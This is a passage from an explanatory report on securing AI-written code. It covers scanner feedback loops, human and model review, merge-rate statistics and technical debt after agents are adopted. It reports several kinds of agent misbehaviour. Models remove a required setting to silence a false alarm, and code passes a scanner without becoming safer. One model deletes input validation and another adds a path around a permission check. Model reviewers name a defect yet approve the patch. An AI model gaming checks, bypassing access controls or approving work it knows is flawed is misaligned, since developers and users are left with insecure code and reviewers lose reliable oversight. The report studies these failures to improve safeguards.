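Lunghi and colleagues compared several versions of this loop. In one, Semgrep ran after each line that the model wrote. When it raised an alert, the researchers' program deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue. In another, the model repaired the finished program using Bandit's findings. A third had no scanner, and the model criticized and revised its own code. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three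 models:

| Tasks | No feedback | Alerts while writing | Repair after writing | Self-review, no scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiskyPy | 52.5% | 64.4% | 66.2% | 63.5% |
| SecEvalPlus | 31.4% | 34.8% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| BaxBench | 38.9% | 28.6% | 2.4% | 37.7% |

*Share of programs that were both working and secure.*

RiskyPy contains only tasks that tend to trigger scanner alerts, so it is the most favourable case for scanners, but self-review gained almost as much as either scanner. Alerts during writing required much less output, at 1.7 times that of a single attempt compared with 18.3 times for self-review. The two other models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family, did not improve significantly. They often broke the program when a repair required restructuring the code.

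The losses on BaxBench came mainly from one false alarm. Its tasks require a server that accepts connections from other machines, which a Semgrep rule warns against. When alerts appeared during writing, the models were prompted to ignore recommendations that conflicted with the task, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. This made the application unreachable, even to the test attacks, so it also looked safer. A team should therefore rerun the functional tests after every repair and filter out alerts about intended behaviour.

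Code can also pass the scanner without becoming safer. On RiskyPy, scanner feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons. With a separate language model as judge, the increase in working, secure programs was significant in only two. The two human experts who checked the model's judgments agreed with each other on only 66% of programs, so the second count is uncertain. Still, scoring repaired code with the scanner that guided the repair risks overstating the benefit.

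*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with other kinds of feedback. GPT-5.4-mini repaired its own code over five rounds, and hidden tests checked whether the result worked and was secure.

| Feedback | Improvement by the feedback's own verdicts | Improvement in the hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL findings | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
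| A model's opinion of the source code | 16.0 points | None |
| Attack tests with results predicted by a model | 11.8 points | 1.7 points worse |
| Attack scripts, judged by what the program did | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |

The last method, FALCON, runs attack scripts against the program and records what happens. Fixed rules then look for signs of a successful attack, and a model judges the unclear cases. FALCON discards any script that causes the harm itself, because such a script would make secure code look vulnerable. The gain was smaller inside full coding agents on SusVibes, where the secure pass rate with GPT-5.4 rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, averaged over three harnesses. FALCON's designers ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest that evidence from running the program is a better guide to repair than CodeQL's findings.

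### Ten rounds of improvement

Each revision can also introduce new vulnerabilities. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten programs that had passed scanners and expert review. They asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times, without tests or human review between rounds. After five rounds there were 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities. The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the early rounds and 6.2 in the last three.

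Requests to improve security caused the fewest new vulnerabilities, 38 of 387. In these cases, GPT-4o sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own or added layers of protection that didn't fit together. GPT-4o is now an old model, and few teams would work without any checks, so the size of the effect may be different in current practice.

Running a scanner between rounds of revision doesn't fully solve the problem. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-Nano revise small programs over ten rounds under different gates. They counted how often a program ended with more serious Semgrep findings than it started with, and how often a reviewing model found more security weaknesses of the kind scanners miss.

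| Gate after each round | More Semgrep findings | More hidden weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% |
| Functional tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep and functional tests | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both, plus a size limit and protected code | 0% | 2.1% |

The researchers conclude that the Semgrep gate made hidden weaknesses more common, perhaps because a clean scan led the model to make larger changes. The percentages are consistent with 96 sequences per gate, which would mean 20 cases against 12, a difference that chance could explain. The result is better evidence that the gate failed to prevent these weaknesses than that it caused them.

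In one case, the user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated users' input. The database queries were still safe, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported anything. In another, the user asked for an administrator shortcut and the model added a path around the permission check. The gate in the last row prevents such changes by rejecting any revision that removes a function or code pattern on a list of protections without an equivalent replacement. A company could protect `require_owner` the same way with a short rule.

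### Warning or blocking

Scanners are often wrong about individual pieces of code. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human judgments of 1,080 AI-written samples. Semgrep's results matched the human judgments for 65% of the samples, and CodeQL's for 61%. People had judged 61% of the samples secure, so a tool that labeled every sample secure would have done as well as CodeQL.

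False alarms waste developers' time, and when they are frequent, developers start ignoring the tool. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes this alert fatigue and cites a survey in which only about 20% of developers actively used security scanners. Agents are more likely to change correct code to satisfy a wrong alert, as the BaxBench result shows, and this can break the program.

Blocking also stops useful work. In the experiment with GPT-5-Nano, a gate without the protected-code list rejected about 42% of the proposed revisions, and the model completed only 72% of its tasks. When the researchers added the list and gave the model lessons from earlier rejections, it completed 77%.

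Whether a rule should block changes depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm the problems it catches could do. Suppose a rule stops 20 changes a month and half of the alerts are false. If each false alarm takes 15 minutes to clear, the rule wastes two and a half hours a month. That is worth accepting to keep SQL injection out of an online shop, but not to enforce the wording of log messages.

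| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| An access key in a commit | Block before it leaves the machine |
| A new package that nobody has approved | Block the installation |
| Original source code in a public package | Block the release |
| A visitor's text in a database query | Block the merge, with a way to record an exception |
| A customer page without `require_owner` | Block the merge |
| A server open to other machines | Warn, because many servers need this setting |

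A team can introduce a rule as a warning, track for a month how many of its alerts are real, and let it block changes if most of them are. On an old codebase, the check should consider only findings that the change adds, or every pull request will fail because of existing flaws. Most scanners let a developer silence an alert with a comment in the code, so the agent shouldn't be able to approve its own exceptions or edit the scanner's settings.

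## Review by people and by other models

Review can catch problems that nobody has turned into a rule or a test. The reviewer, a person or another model, compares the change with what the project needs, including needs the request left out. By contrast, the rule that blocks a customer page without `require_owner` works because someone at the shop already knew that such pages need an ownership check.

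### What a reviewer can catch

Even if the invoice page has its ownership check and passes every test and scan, someone who knows the shop may still send it back. Some business customers share one account among several employees, and only their accountants should see invoices, but the request didn't mention this. The agent may also have chosen a poor design, such as copying each invoice into a public folder under a long random name. The test with two customers passes because the page blocks other customers, but anyone who gets a link to the file can open it without signing in. Or the shop may already have a receipts page that could show invoices after a small change, so the new page shouldn't be added.

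*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 567 that the same developers made without it. When maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, rejected the agent's work, it was usually because of the project's circumstances, such as an alternative solution or a pull request that was too large, rather than faults in the code.

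### Size, time and fluent code

Reviewers have to understand code before they can apply what they know to it, and agents often make that harder by combining several changes in one pull request. Watanabe and colleagues found that 39.9% of the merged Claude Code pull requests they classified had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the others. If a pull request combines a bug fix with a cleanup, for example, the reviewer has to work out which lines belong to each.

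*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Reviewers are also short of time. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. In one project it mentions, a single contributor used an agent to open as many pull requests over three days as that person had written by hand during the three years before.

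Reviewers are used to reading clear names and tidy comments as signs that a human author took care, but a model produces them whether or not the logic is right. In the audit of live applications, for example, the `encrypt` function only encoded its input.

### Maintainers judge patches that passed the tests

The best evidence of what reviewers add to automated tests comes from a study by METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects that uses automated tests to decide whether a patch has solved an issue. METR paid four maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to judge 296 patches by five models as they would judge any pull request. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written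 a patch.

The maintainers also judged 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged before the study, and accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore expressed the models' results as a share of the human result, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

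The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the issue, some broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's standards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. The study had no separate category for vulnerabilities, so it can't show how many the maintainers noticed.

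Each agent in the study had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments, and METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. On the other hand, the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. They also worked without the project's usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different today.

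In METR's study, maintainers declined about a third of the human-written baseline patches, which their own projects had already accepted. With only 47 of these patches, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Still, whether a patch is approved depends partly on who reviews it.

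### What a merge rate measures

The often-quoted figure that projects merge 84% of agents' pull requests comes from Watanabe and colleagues. They searched GitHub projects with at least ten stars for pull requests from February 24 to April 30, 2025 whose description contained the phrase "Generated with Claude Code".

| | With Claude Code | Same developers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
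| Merged without revision, share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Merged without revision, share of all (calculated) | 46.0% | 53.2% |

When someone revised an agent's pull request before it was merged, the revision included a bug fix in 47.7% of cases. These cases make up about one in five of all merged agent pull requests. Some defects are therefore caught between submission and merge, although a failing test rather than a reviewer may have revealed some of them.

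The 84% merge rate applies to this sample, not to agents in general. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests and gives merge rates of 59% for Claude Code, 65% for Cursor and 54% for Devin. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates 84% for Claude and 74% for Codex. Claude Code's rate ranges from 59% to 84% depending on which projects and developers the researchers included. Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 pull requests because they couldn't find enough matching work by the same person in the same project. This probably removed many newcomers, and projects may accept newcomers' work less readily.

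Even a representative merge rate would not measure code quality. Projects reject good code, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a manually classified sample in which most rejections came from abandonment by reviewers, duplicate pull requests, and failing builds or tests. Projects also merge many agent pull requests that no second person has reviewed, as Amplifying's sample showed.

Reviewers approve a change both when it has no flaws and when they miss them. The flaws in SecureVibeBench all came from commits that people wrote and the projects kept. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge indicates little about the quality of the code afterwards. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) express the same reservation about the 84% in *A Few Pages of Markdown*. A team would learn more about whether its reviewers catch vulnerabilities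 by planting a few known flaws than by looking at its merge rate.

### Experiments with reviewers

The two best-known early experiments, by Perry and colleagues and by Sandoval and colleagues in 2022 and 2023, tested people who wrote code with an AI assistant, not people who reviewed finished changes. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) compares them. Perry's 47 participants either used OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model or worked without help. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks and were more likely to think it was secure. In one task, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), 36% of them wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. Sandoval's 58 participants did a single task in C, and the assistant made only a marginal difference.

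*Helpful or Harmful?* attributes the disagreement to the tasks. That fits a third experiment it cites, with 25 participants, in which GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two memory problems. An assistant does much more harm where it readily offers an insecure pattern that a person would have avoided than where people make the same mistakes unaided. The models in these studies are long obsolete, so the percentages are not evidence about current agents. The finding that users are overconfident may still hold. In a later experiment with 76 participants, researchers rigged ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure hash function, and warnings did not overcome participants' reliance on its advice.

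Newer work on review has mostly asked whether people treat code differently when they believe a model wrote it. They say they do. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, each of whom answered the same questions about human and AI pull requests:

| Answer | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks approval if some uncertainty remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
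| Counts own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Pauses the review if it is unclear who is responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

About 65% also said that they trust AI pull requests less at the outset, but this bias is much weaker in experiments. Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers code labeled as written by a person or by an AI, and the labels had no statistically supported effect on what the developers accepted. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) had participants review four pieces of code with randomly assigned authors and a line in the commit message saying whether AI had helped. The author's seniority biased the reviews, but the disclosure of AI did not.

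*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations while they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labeled as the work of an invented AI tool. Participants looked at the labeled passages for longer, by up to 60% in the more complex ones. The length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely someone reads, did not change. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped.

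None of these experiments measured the share of vulnerabilities that professional reviewers find in pull requests from current agents, which is the number that matters most for a decision about human review. Labels alone are unlikely to raise that share, but giving reviewers better material may do more. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt printed with the label, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. A team can attach the prompt to each pull request, ask for one purpose per pull request, and name a person who can explain the change.

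### CodeRabbit's factors of 1.7 and 2.74

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) is the usual source for the claim that AI-written code has more problems than human code. It covers 470 open-source pull requests. The 320 co-authored by AI had an average of 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 for the other 150.

The company couldn't confirm who wrote each pull request, so it looked for signs of AI use and assumed that pull requests without them were human work. It acknowledges that some of these may have been misclassified. Undetected AI code in the human group would probably make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

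The way the issues were counted is a bigger concern. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that automated tooling reviewed the pull requests, and the findings follow CodeRabbit's own classification. CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer, which its announcement recommends as part of the remedy, so its own product almost certainly produced the counts. An "issue" is something the tool commented on, and nobody has reported how many of the comments were correct.

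The comparison is also per pull request, and agents' changes tend to be longer. CodeRabbit's announcement doesn't give the sizes, but 1.7 times as many lines would explain the whole difference.

CodeRabbit's margins of error are probably too narrow. It used Poisson rate ratios, which assume that issues occur independently. If they did, with an average of 10.83 issues per pull request, about one pull request in ten would have 15 or more. In the data, the worst tenth of the AI pull requests had 26 or more, so issues cluster, and a few bad pull requests affect the average more than the method allows for.

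CodeRabbit reported that security issues were "up to 2.74× higher", so 2.74 is the largest increase among several types of issue. The figure is for cross-site scripting, as the list in Pixee's *AI Code Ships With 2.74× More Security Flaws* (2025) shows, but it is often quoted as the increase in all security flaws, including in that article's headline.

| Type of issue | AI pull requests compared with human ones |
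| --- | --- |
| Cross-site scripting | 2.74 times |
| Insecure object references, such as the invoice flaw | 1.91 times |
| Improper password handling | 1.88 times |
| All security issues | About 1.5 times |
| All issues | 1.7 times |

Security issues thus rose slightly less than issues in general. The study is evidence only that, in 2025, one AI reviewer found more to comment on in pull requests that showed signs of AI use.

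### A model as the reviewer

In many projects, a model now reviews changes before or instead of a person. Among 207 open-source projects in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), 46% adopted AI reviewers gradually and the rest switched rapidly.

A useful reviewer has to reject bad changes without rejecting good ones. Shen and colleagues measured how well three Claude 5.5 models, each running in Claude Code, did both. The models reviewed 90 agent-written patches for Django that had all passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Stricter tests and a manual check of every label showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The models could read the project's files and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and couldn't see the stricter tests. Each model reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

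| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% | $0.04 / $0.09 / $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% | $0.02 / $0.03 / $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% | $0.002 / $0.004 / $0.008 |

Every combination accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. What this means for a team depends on how many wrong patches arrive. Shen and colleagues counted 16.7% among Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. With Opus 5.5 at medium effort, 1,000 such patches would turn out roughly like this:

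```
                 Arrive    Accepted
Wrong patches       167          79
Correct patches     833         785

Correct share     83.3%       90.9%
```

The review removes about half of the wrong patches for about $95 in total, which is good value, but it misses too many to be the only check.

These figures may understate how well the models did. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, an AI model judged in a later analysis that the original issue didn't require the behaviour the stricter test checked, so accepting them could be defensible. Only six patches clearly violated the issue, and Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted one of them. Most of the false alarms were also reasonable, since in 18 of 27 the reviewer named a real defect that the official fix shares.

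In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect that made the patch wrong but still approved it. Agents also sometimes name a security risk and still deliver the insecure code. If a gate uses only the verdict, the reviewer's concerns are lost, so it makes sense to pass them to a person or back to the agent even when the verdict is positive.

These results are about functional defects. The instructions let the models comment on security but not reject a patch for it. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested security review directly by asking models to look for security flaws in code they had written. It used 89 pieces of code that the researchers had proved vulnerable with Z3, a program for solving logical formulas. The models recognized 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (79%). The test doesn't measure false alarms, because all 89 were vulnerable and a model that flagged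 everything would have scored 100%. Detection is harder when code is designed to deceive. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which a model judged security patches of this kind with an average accuracy of 55.4%.

A review comment helps only if someone acts on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that when an AI agent started a review, 85% to 87% of the conversations ended after its first comment. Some developers may have corrected the code without replying, but reviews of human code by humans led to related code changes significantly more often than reviews that involved AI agents. Some of the agents' comments may have gone unanswered because they weren't useful. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites a study of 17 professional developers in which only 18% of an older AI tool's security alerts were useful without significant problems. A team can check whether its AI reviewer is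 worth keeping by counting how many of the reviewer's comments lead to a change.

### Whether the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

The 70 recognized flaws in *Broken by Default* show that a model can often identify in review the mistakes it made while writing. Yet when Deng and colleagues replayed past vulnerabilities, adding "review your changes" to the prompt barely helped. This may be because *Broken by Default* asked for security flaws, while Deng's prompt let the agent decide what to look for. Consistent with this, Kabanov found that a threat model followed by a dedicated security review improved the code. A reviewing model should therefore get a specific task, such as "list who can open each new address, and say where the code checks this".

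A second model might still miss what the first one missed, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. Shen and colleagues' results allow a partial test, because two models of one family reviewed the same wrong patches:

```
Missed by Opus 5.5 at medium effort           26 of 55
Missed by Haiku 5.5 at high effort            28 of 55

Missed by both, if the misses were unrelated  26 × 28 / 55 = about 13
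Missed by both, in the experiment             21
```

The two models missed the same incorrect patches much more often than they would by chance. A team that rejected a patch whenever either model objected would stop 34 of the 55 incorrect patches instead of 29. It would also reject up to six of the 35 correct patches instead of two.

This overlap doesn't prove that the shared model family is the cause. Some patches are hard, and a model from another company might have missed them too. The experiment included no such model, and it didn't vary whether the reviewer came from the same family as the agent that wrote the patch. Choosing a reviewer model from a different company is reasonable because it usually costs no more, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

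One shared weakness, which involves memorized fixes, has more direct evidence. Opus 5.5 could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from memory. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it remembered completely and 27% for issues whose fix it remembered in part. It may have approved patches that resembled the fix it knew without checking the details, but the issues it remembered completely may also have been harder to judge. Its performance could be different on private code, where it has no fix to remember.

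### The price of reading everything

Human review costs far more than generating the code. Haynes works this out for Claude Fable 5.1's run on SusVibes. Nothing on the surface distinguishes its 67 secure patches from the other 89 working ones, so someone has to read all 156. Haynes assumes half an hour per patch and $100 for an hour of an engineer's time:

```
Review        156 × 0.5 hours × $100      = $7,800
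Generation                                  $672

Per secure patch, generation only    $672 / 67               = $10
Per secure patch, with review        ($672 + $7,800) / 67    = $126
```

The review takes 78 hours, or about two working weeks. Cheaper models don't reduce this time, and models that complete more tasks increase it. The $126 estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewers recognize every secure patch in half an hour.

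A team can cut the total by reading only the high-risk changes in full. In SusVibes that would save nothing, since every task concerns code that once had a vulnerability. In ordinary work, many changes can do little harm. Suppose that a quarter of 156 changes touch logins, payments, customer data or file access. The team reads those in full, gives the others a five-minute look, and has a model review all of them at the price of Opus 5.5 at medium effort:

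```
High-risk changes, in full      39 × 30 minutes     = $1,950
Other changes, short look      117 × 5 minutes      =   $975
Model review of everything     156 × $0.095         =    $15

Total                                                 $2,940
```

Reading only the high-risk changes in full and giving the other 117 a short look would cost $2,925, which is 62% less than the $7,800 for reading every change in full. Whether the extra $4,875 is worth spending depends on how many vulnerabilities the other 117 contain. If 15% of the high-risk changes and 1% of the others have one, a full reading finds half of them, and a short look finds none, then each vulnerability found costs about $670 among the high-risk changes and about $8,300 among the others.

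The result is sensitive to the 1%, which depends on how the team sorts its changes. Someone who sorts by title or size could easily class "add invoice download page" as harmless. The team should sort changes by what the code can reach, which here is every customer's invoices.

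## Technical debt, reverts and failures after the merge

Some problems with a code change appear only after the merge, during the years the team works with the code. The change may break something and have to be reverted, or it may work correctly but make later changes slower. Projects that adopt coding agents tend to end up with more complex code and more warnings, but studies that follow individual pull requests often find agents' changes no worse than people's. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

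### What researchers count as debt

Nobody can measure technical debt directly, so researchers use substitutes. Three of them come from SonarQube, a static analysis program. It counts warnings about possible reliability, maintainability and security problems. Some are false alarms, so the count is closer to the amount of checking a project needs than to its number of defects. It also measures duplication, the share of lines in blocks that appear more than once, and cognitive complexity, which estimates how hard code is to follow. A branch or loop adds one point to the complexity score, plus one for each level of nesting around it:

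```
if signed_in:                        +1
    if owns(invoice):                +2
        if not cancelled(invoice):   +3
            send(invoice)            total 6

if not signed_in: stop               +1
if not owns(invoice): stop           +1
if cancelled(invoice): stop          +1
send(invoice)                        total 3
```

Both versions send the invoice in the same cases, but anyone editing the nested one has to keep three conditions in mind at once.

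The other common substitute is later rework, such as reverts (commits that undo an earlier change), bug fixes, or the time until someone edits a line. Rework is ambiguous because people also edit code to add features, and a line may survive for years because everyone is afraid to change it.

### Comparing changes over time

Projects grow and accumulate warnings with or without agents, so a before-and-after comparison would blame the agent for growth that would have happened anyway. Difference-in-differences compares the change in projects that adopt an agent with the change over the same period in similar projects that don't. With invented numbers:

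```
                          Before    After    Growth
Projects with an agent     1,000    1,500    × 1.50
Similar projects           1,000    1,150    × 1.15

Estimated effect           1.50 / 1.15 = 1.30, or 30% more warnings
```

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the agent. If a team adopts an agent because it is about to start a large new feature, the agent's estimated effect will include the feature's complexity. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the agent, but they can check whether the two groups grew at similar rates in the months before adoption.

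Projects also adopt agents at different times. The main studies therefore fit a statistical model only to the months when a project had no agent. The model predicts what an adopter's values would have been without the agent, using the project's usual level, the general trend in that month, and factors such as the project's age and size. The estimated effect is the average gap between the real and predicted values. The calculation uses logarithms, so a gap of 0.264 means e^0.264 = 1.30, again 30% more.

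### Cursor and the agents that followed

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this method to 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects for comparison. They dated adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file. The median project had three contributors.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for agents that open their own pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. It separated 401 projects with no visible trace of an AI code editor from 117 that had used one before their first agent pull request.

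| Outcome | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits per month | (+2.6%) | +36.3% | (+3.1%) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | (−6.3%) |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | (+19.0%) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Duplication | (+7.0%) | (+7.9%) | (−0.9%) |

*Average change after adoption, relative to similar projects. Results in parentheses are not statistically significant.*

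In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. This gain was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

Much of that increase came from the projects having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for codebase growth in a second analysis, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%. Cursor users therefore produced warnings at about the rate expected for the amount of code they wrote, but their code was somewhat more complex.

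The second analysis also estimated how far debt slows later work. The paper states that doubling complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by 64.5%, and doubling warnings by 50.3%. Its published coefficients imply smaller reductions:

```
Doubling complexity    2^(-0.718) = 0.61    39% fewer lines
Doubling warnings      2^(-0.588) = 0.67    33% fewer lines

Cursor's average rise in complexity
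                       1.416^(-0.718) = 0.78    22% fewer lines
```

A 22% slowdown is worth avoiding, but it is too small to cancel the first month's gain. He et al. suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Output stayed higher in months when someone was still editing the Cursor settings.

The increases usually quoted for autonomous agents, 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity, are unweighted averages of the two groups in the table, although one group is more than three times as large as the other. The 35% rise in complexity among projects without an earlier AI editor is a more reliable estimate, because complexity in the other group was already significantly above the predicted level two months before the first agent pull request. Something else, possibly the AI editor, had already begun to raise it.

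Complexity was also still rising when the observation ended. In projects that had not used an AI editor before, it was 21% above the predicted level in the month of adoption and about 49% above it five months later. Unlike the Cursor projects, these projects kept some of their extra speed throughout the six months. Projects that had already used an AI editor gained almost no speed, but their complexity increased too.

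Both studies cover tools from 2024 and 2025, and some of the comparison projects probably used AI without leaving a trace, so the percentages may be wrong for current agents. But two overlapping research groups found effects in the same direction with different tools, and in the Cursor study the effect was stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings also made most of the commits.

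### Projects with and without AI configuration

An average increase of 35% can conceal large differences between teams. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues went back to the agent projects in August 2026 and separated those that had committed configuration for AI tools from those that had not. Configuration here includes rules files, tool settings, coding standards and reusable skills. These are the results for projects without an earlier AI editor:

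| Outcome | No AI configuration | With AI configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Duplication | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose half as much in the configured projects, even though they added more code. A rules file could have this effect if it contains instructions for the agent to reuse existing functions or run a code checker before finishing.

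The files may also just be a sign of a disciplined team. Someone who writes down coding standards for an agent probably also reviews its pull requests and maintains the tests, and those habits would limit complexity without any file. The configured projects were more established, with a median of 174 stars against 55, and 389 pull requests against 87. Their teams may also have used better models. The method removes fixed differences between projects, but not differences in how teams handle an agent once they have one.

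The timing further weakens the evidence that the files help. Only 3.8% of the configured projects in this comparison had committed any such file before the month they adopted an agent. The rest added one that month or later, and the researchers grouped projects by the files present in November 2025. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that some teams may have added a file because quality was already slipping, in which case the true benefit would be larger than the measured gap. The benefit could also be smaller, if the teams that add files are those still taking care of their projects months later.

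The gap could be due to chance. The effect on complexity is 0.423 on the logarithmic scale without configuration (standard error 0.118) and 0.236 with it (standard error 0.077). If the two estimates were independent, a difference at least this large would turn up almost one time in five even if there were no real difference. This is only a rough check because the estimates share comparison projects, but it supports the researchers' description of the result as a hypothesis.

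Few teams seem to maintain these files. In a separate sample of private company repositories, developers committed 73.8% of AI configuration files once and never changed them. Robbes and colleagues found a lower share, but they counted whole open-source projects. A file that nobody updates can still help if its rules stay valid. But agents break many written rules even when those rules are in their context, so an unmaintained file seems unlikely to halve the growth in complexity by itself. Writing one takes an hour or two and is worth doing, as long as the team doesn't expect it to replace tests and review.

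### Following 37,623 pull requests

The evidence most favourable to agents comes from *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 4,027 by people from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan searched the added lines for eight kinds of security smell, such as passwords in the code or database queries built from text, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Passwords and keys accounted for much of the difference (0.9% against 2.2%). By contrast, CodeRabbit's AI reviewer commented more on AI pull requests than on human ones.

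Rates varied more among the agents than between agents and people. Cursor's rate was 1.6% and Claude Code's was 9.5%, but the Claude Code figure comes from only 241 pull requests, which had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people's pull requests. Codex supplied 59% of the agent pull requests that Kraishan scanned for code smells, so the overall agent rate of 2.9% mostly reflects Codex.

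Kraishan then followed the merged pull requests for 90 days:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only the rates for Codex and Devin differ significantly from the human rate. All the rates are approximate, because Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. As described, this method would also count reverts of other changes to the same file, and it would miss a developer who rewrites the code without mentioning a revert.

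The smell counts rely on pattern matching, which can flag harmless code and miss real flaws. An early version of one pattern mistook ordinary import lines for unsafe file paths and inflated that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. Patterns of this kind also cannot find a missing ownership check.

People also chose which tasks to give to agents. A developer may give Codex a small, well-defined job and keep the risky redesign, which would make Codex's results look better for reasons unrelated to the quality of its code. Codex users normally look at the result before they open a pull request, so Codex's bad attempts may never have entered the data. The human pull requests come from 810 projects, but fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests come from those projects. All the projects have more than 100 stars, and popular projects probably review code more strictly than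 a small company does. The data end in July 2025, before any current model was released.

Kraishan had review records only for agents' pull requests, and the share covered ranged from 5.4% for Codex to 51.2% for Copilot. Without the same records for people's work, we can't tell whether a low revert rate reflects good code or careful reviewers. Among the agents, Copilot's pull requests received the most attention, with an average of 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes. Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, probably because they were so large. Their median wait was 12.6 hours, compared with one to four hours for the others.

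### How long agents' code lasts

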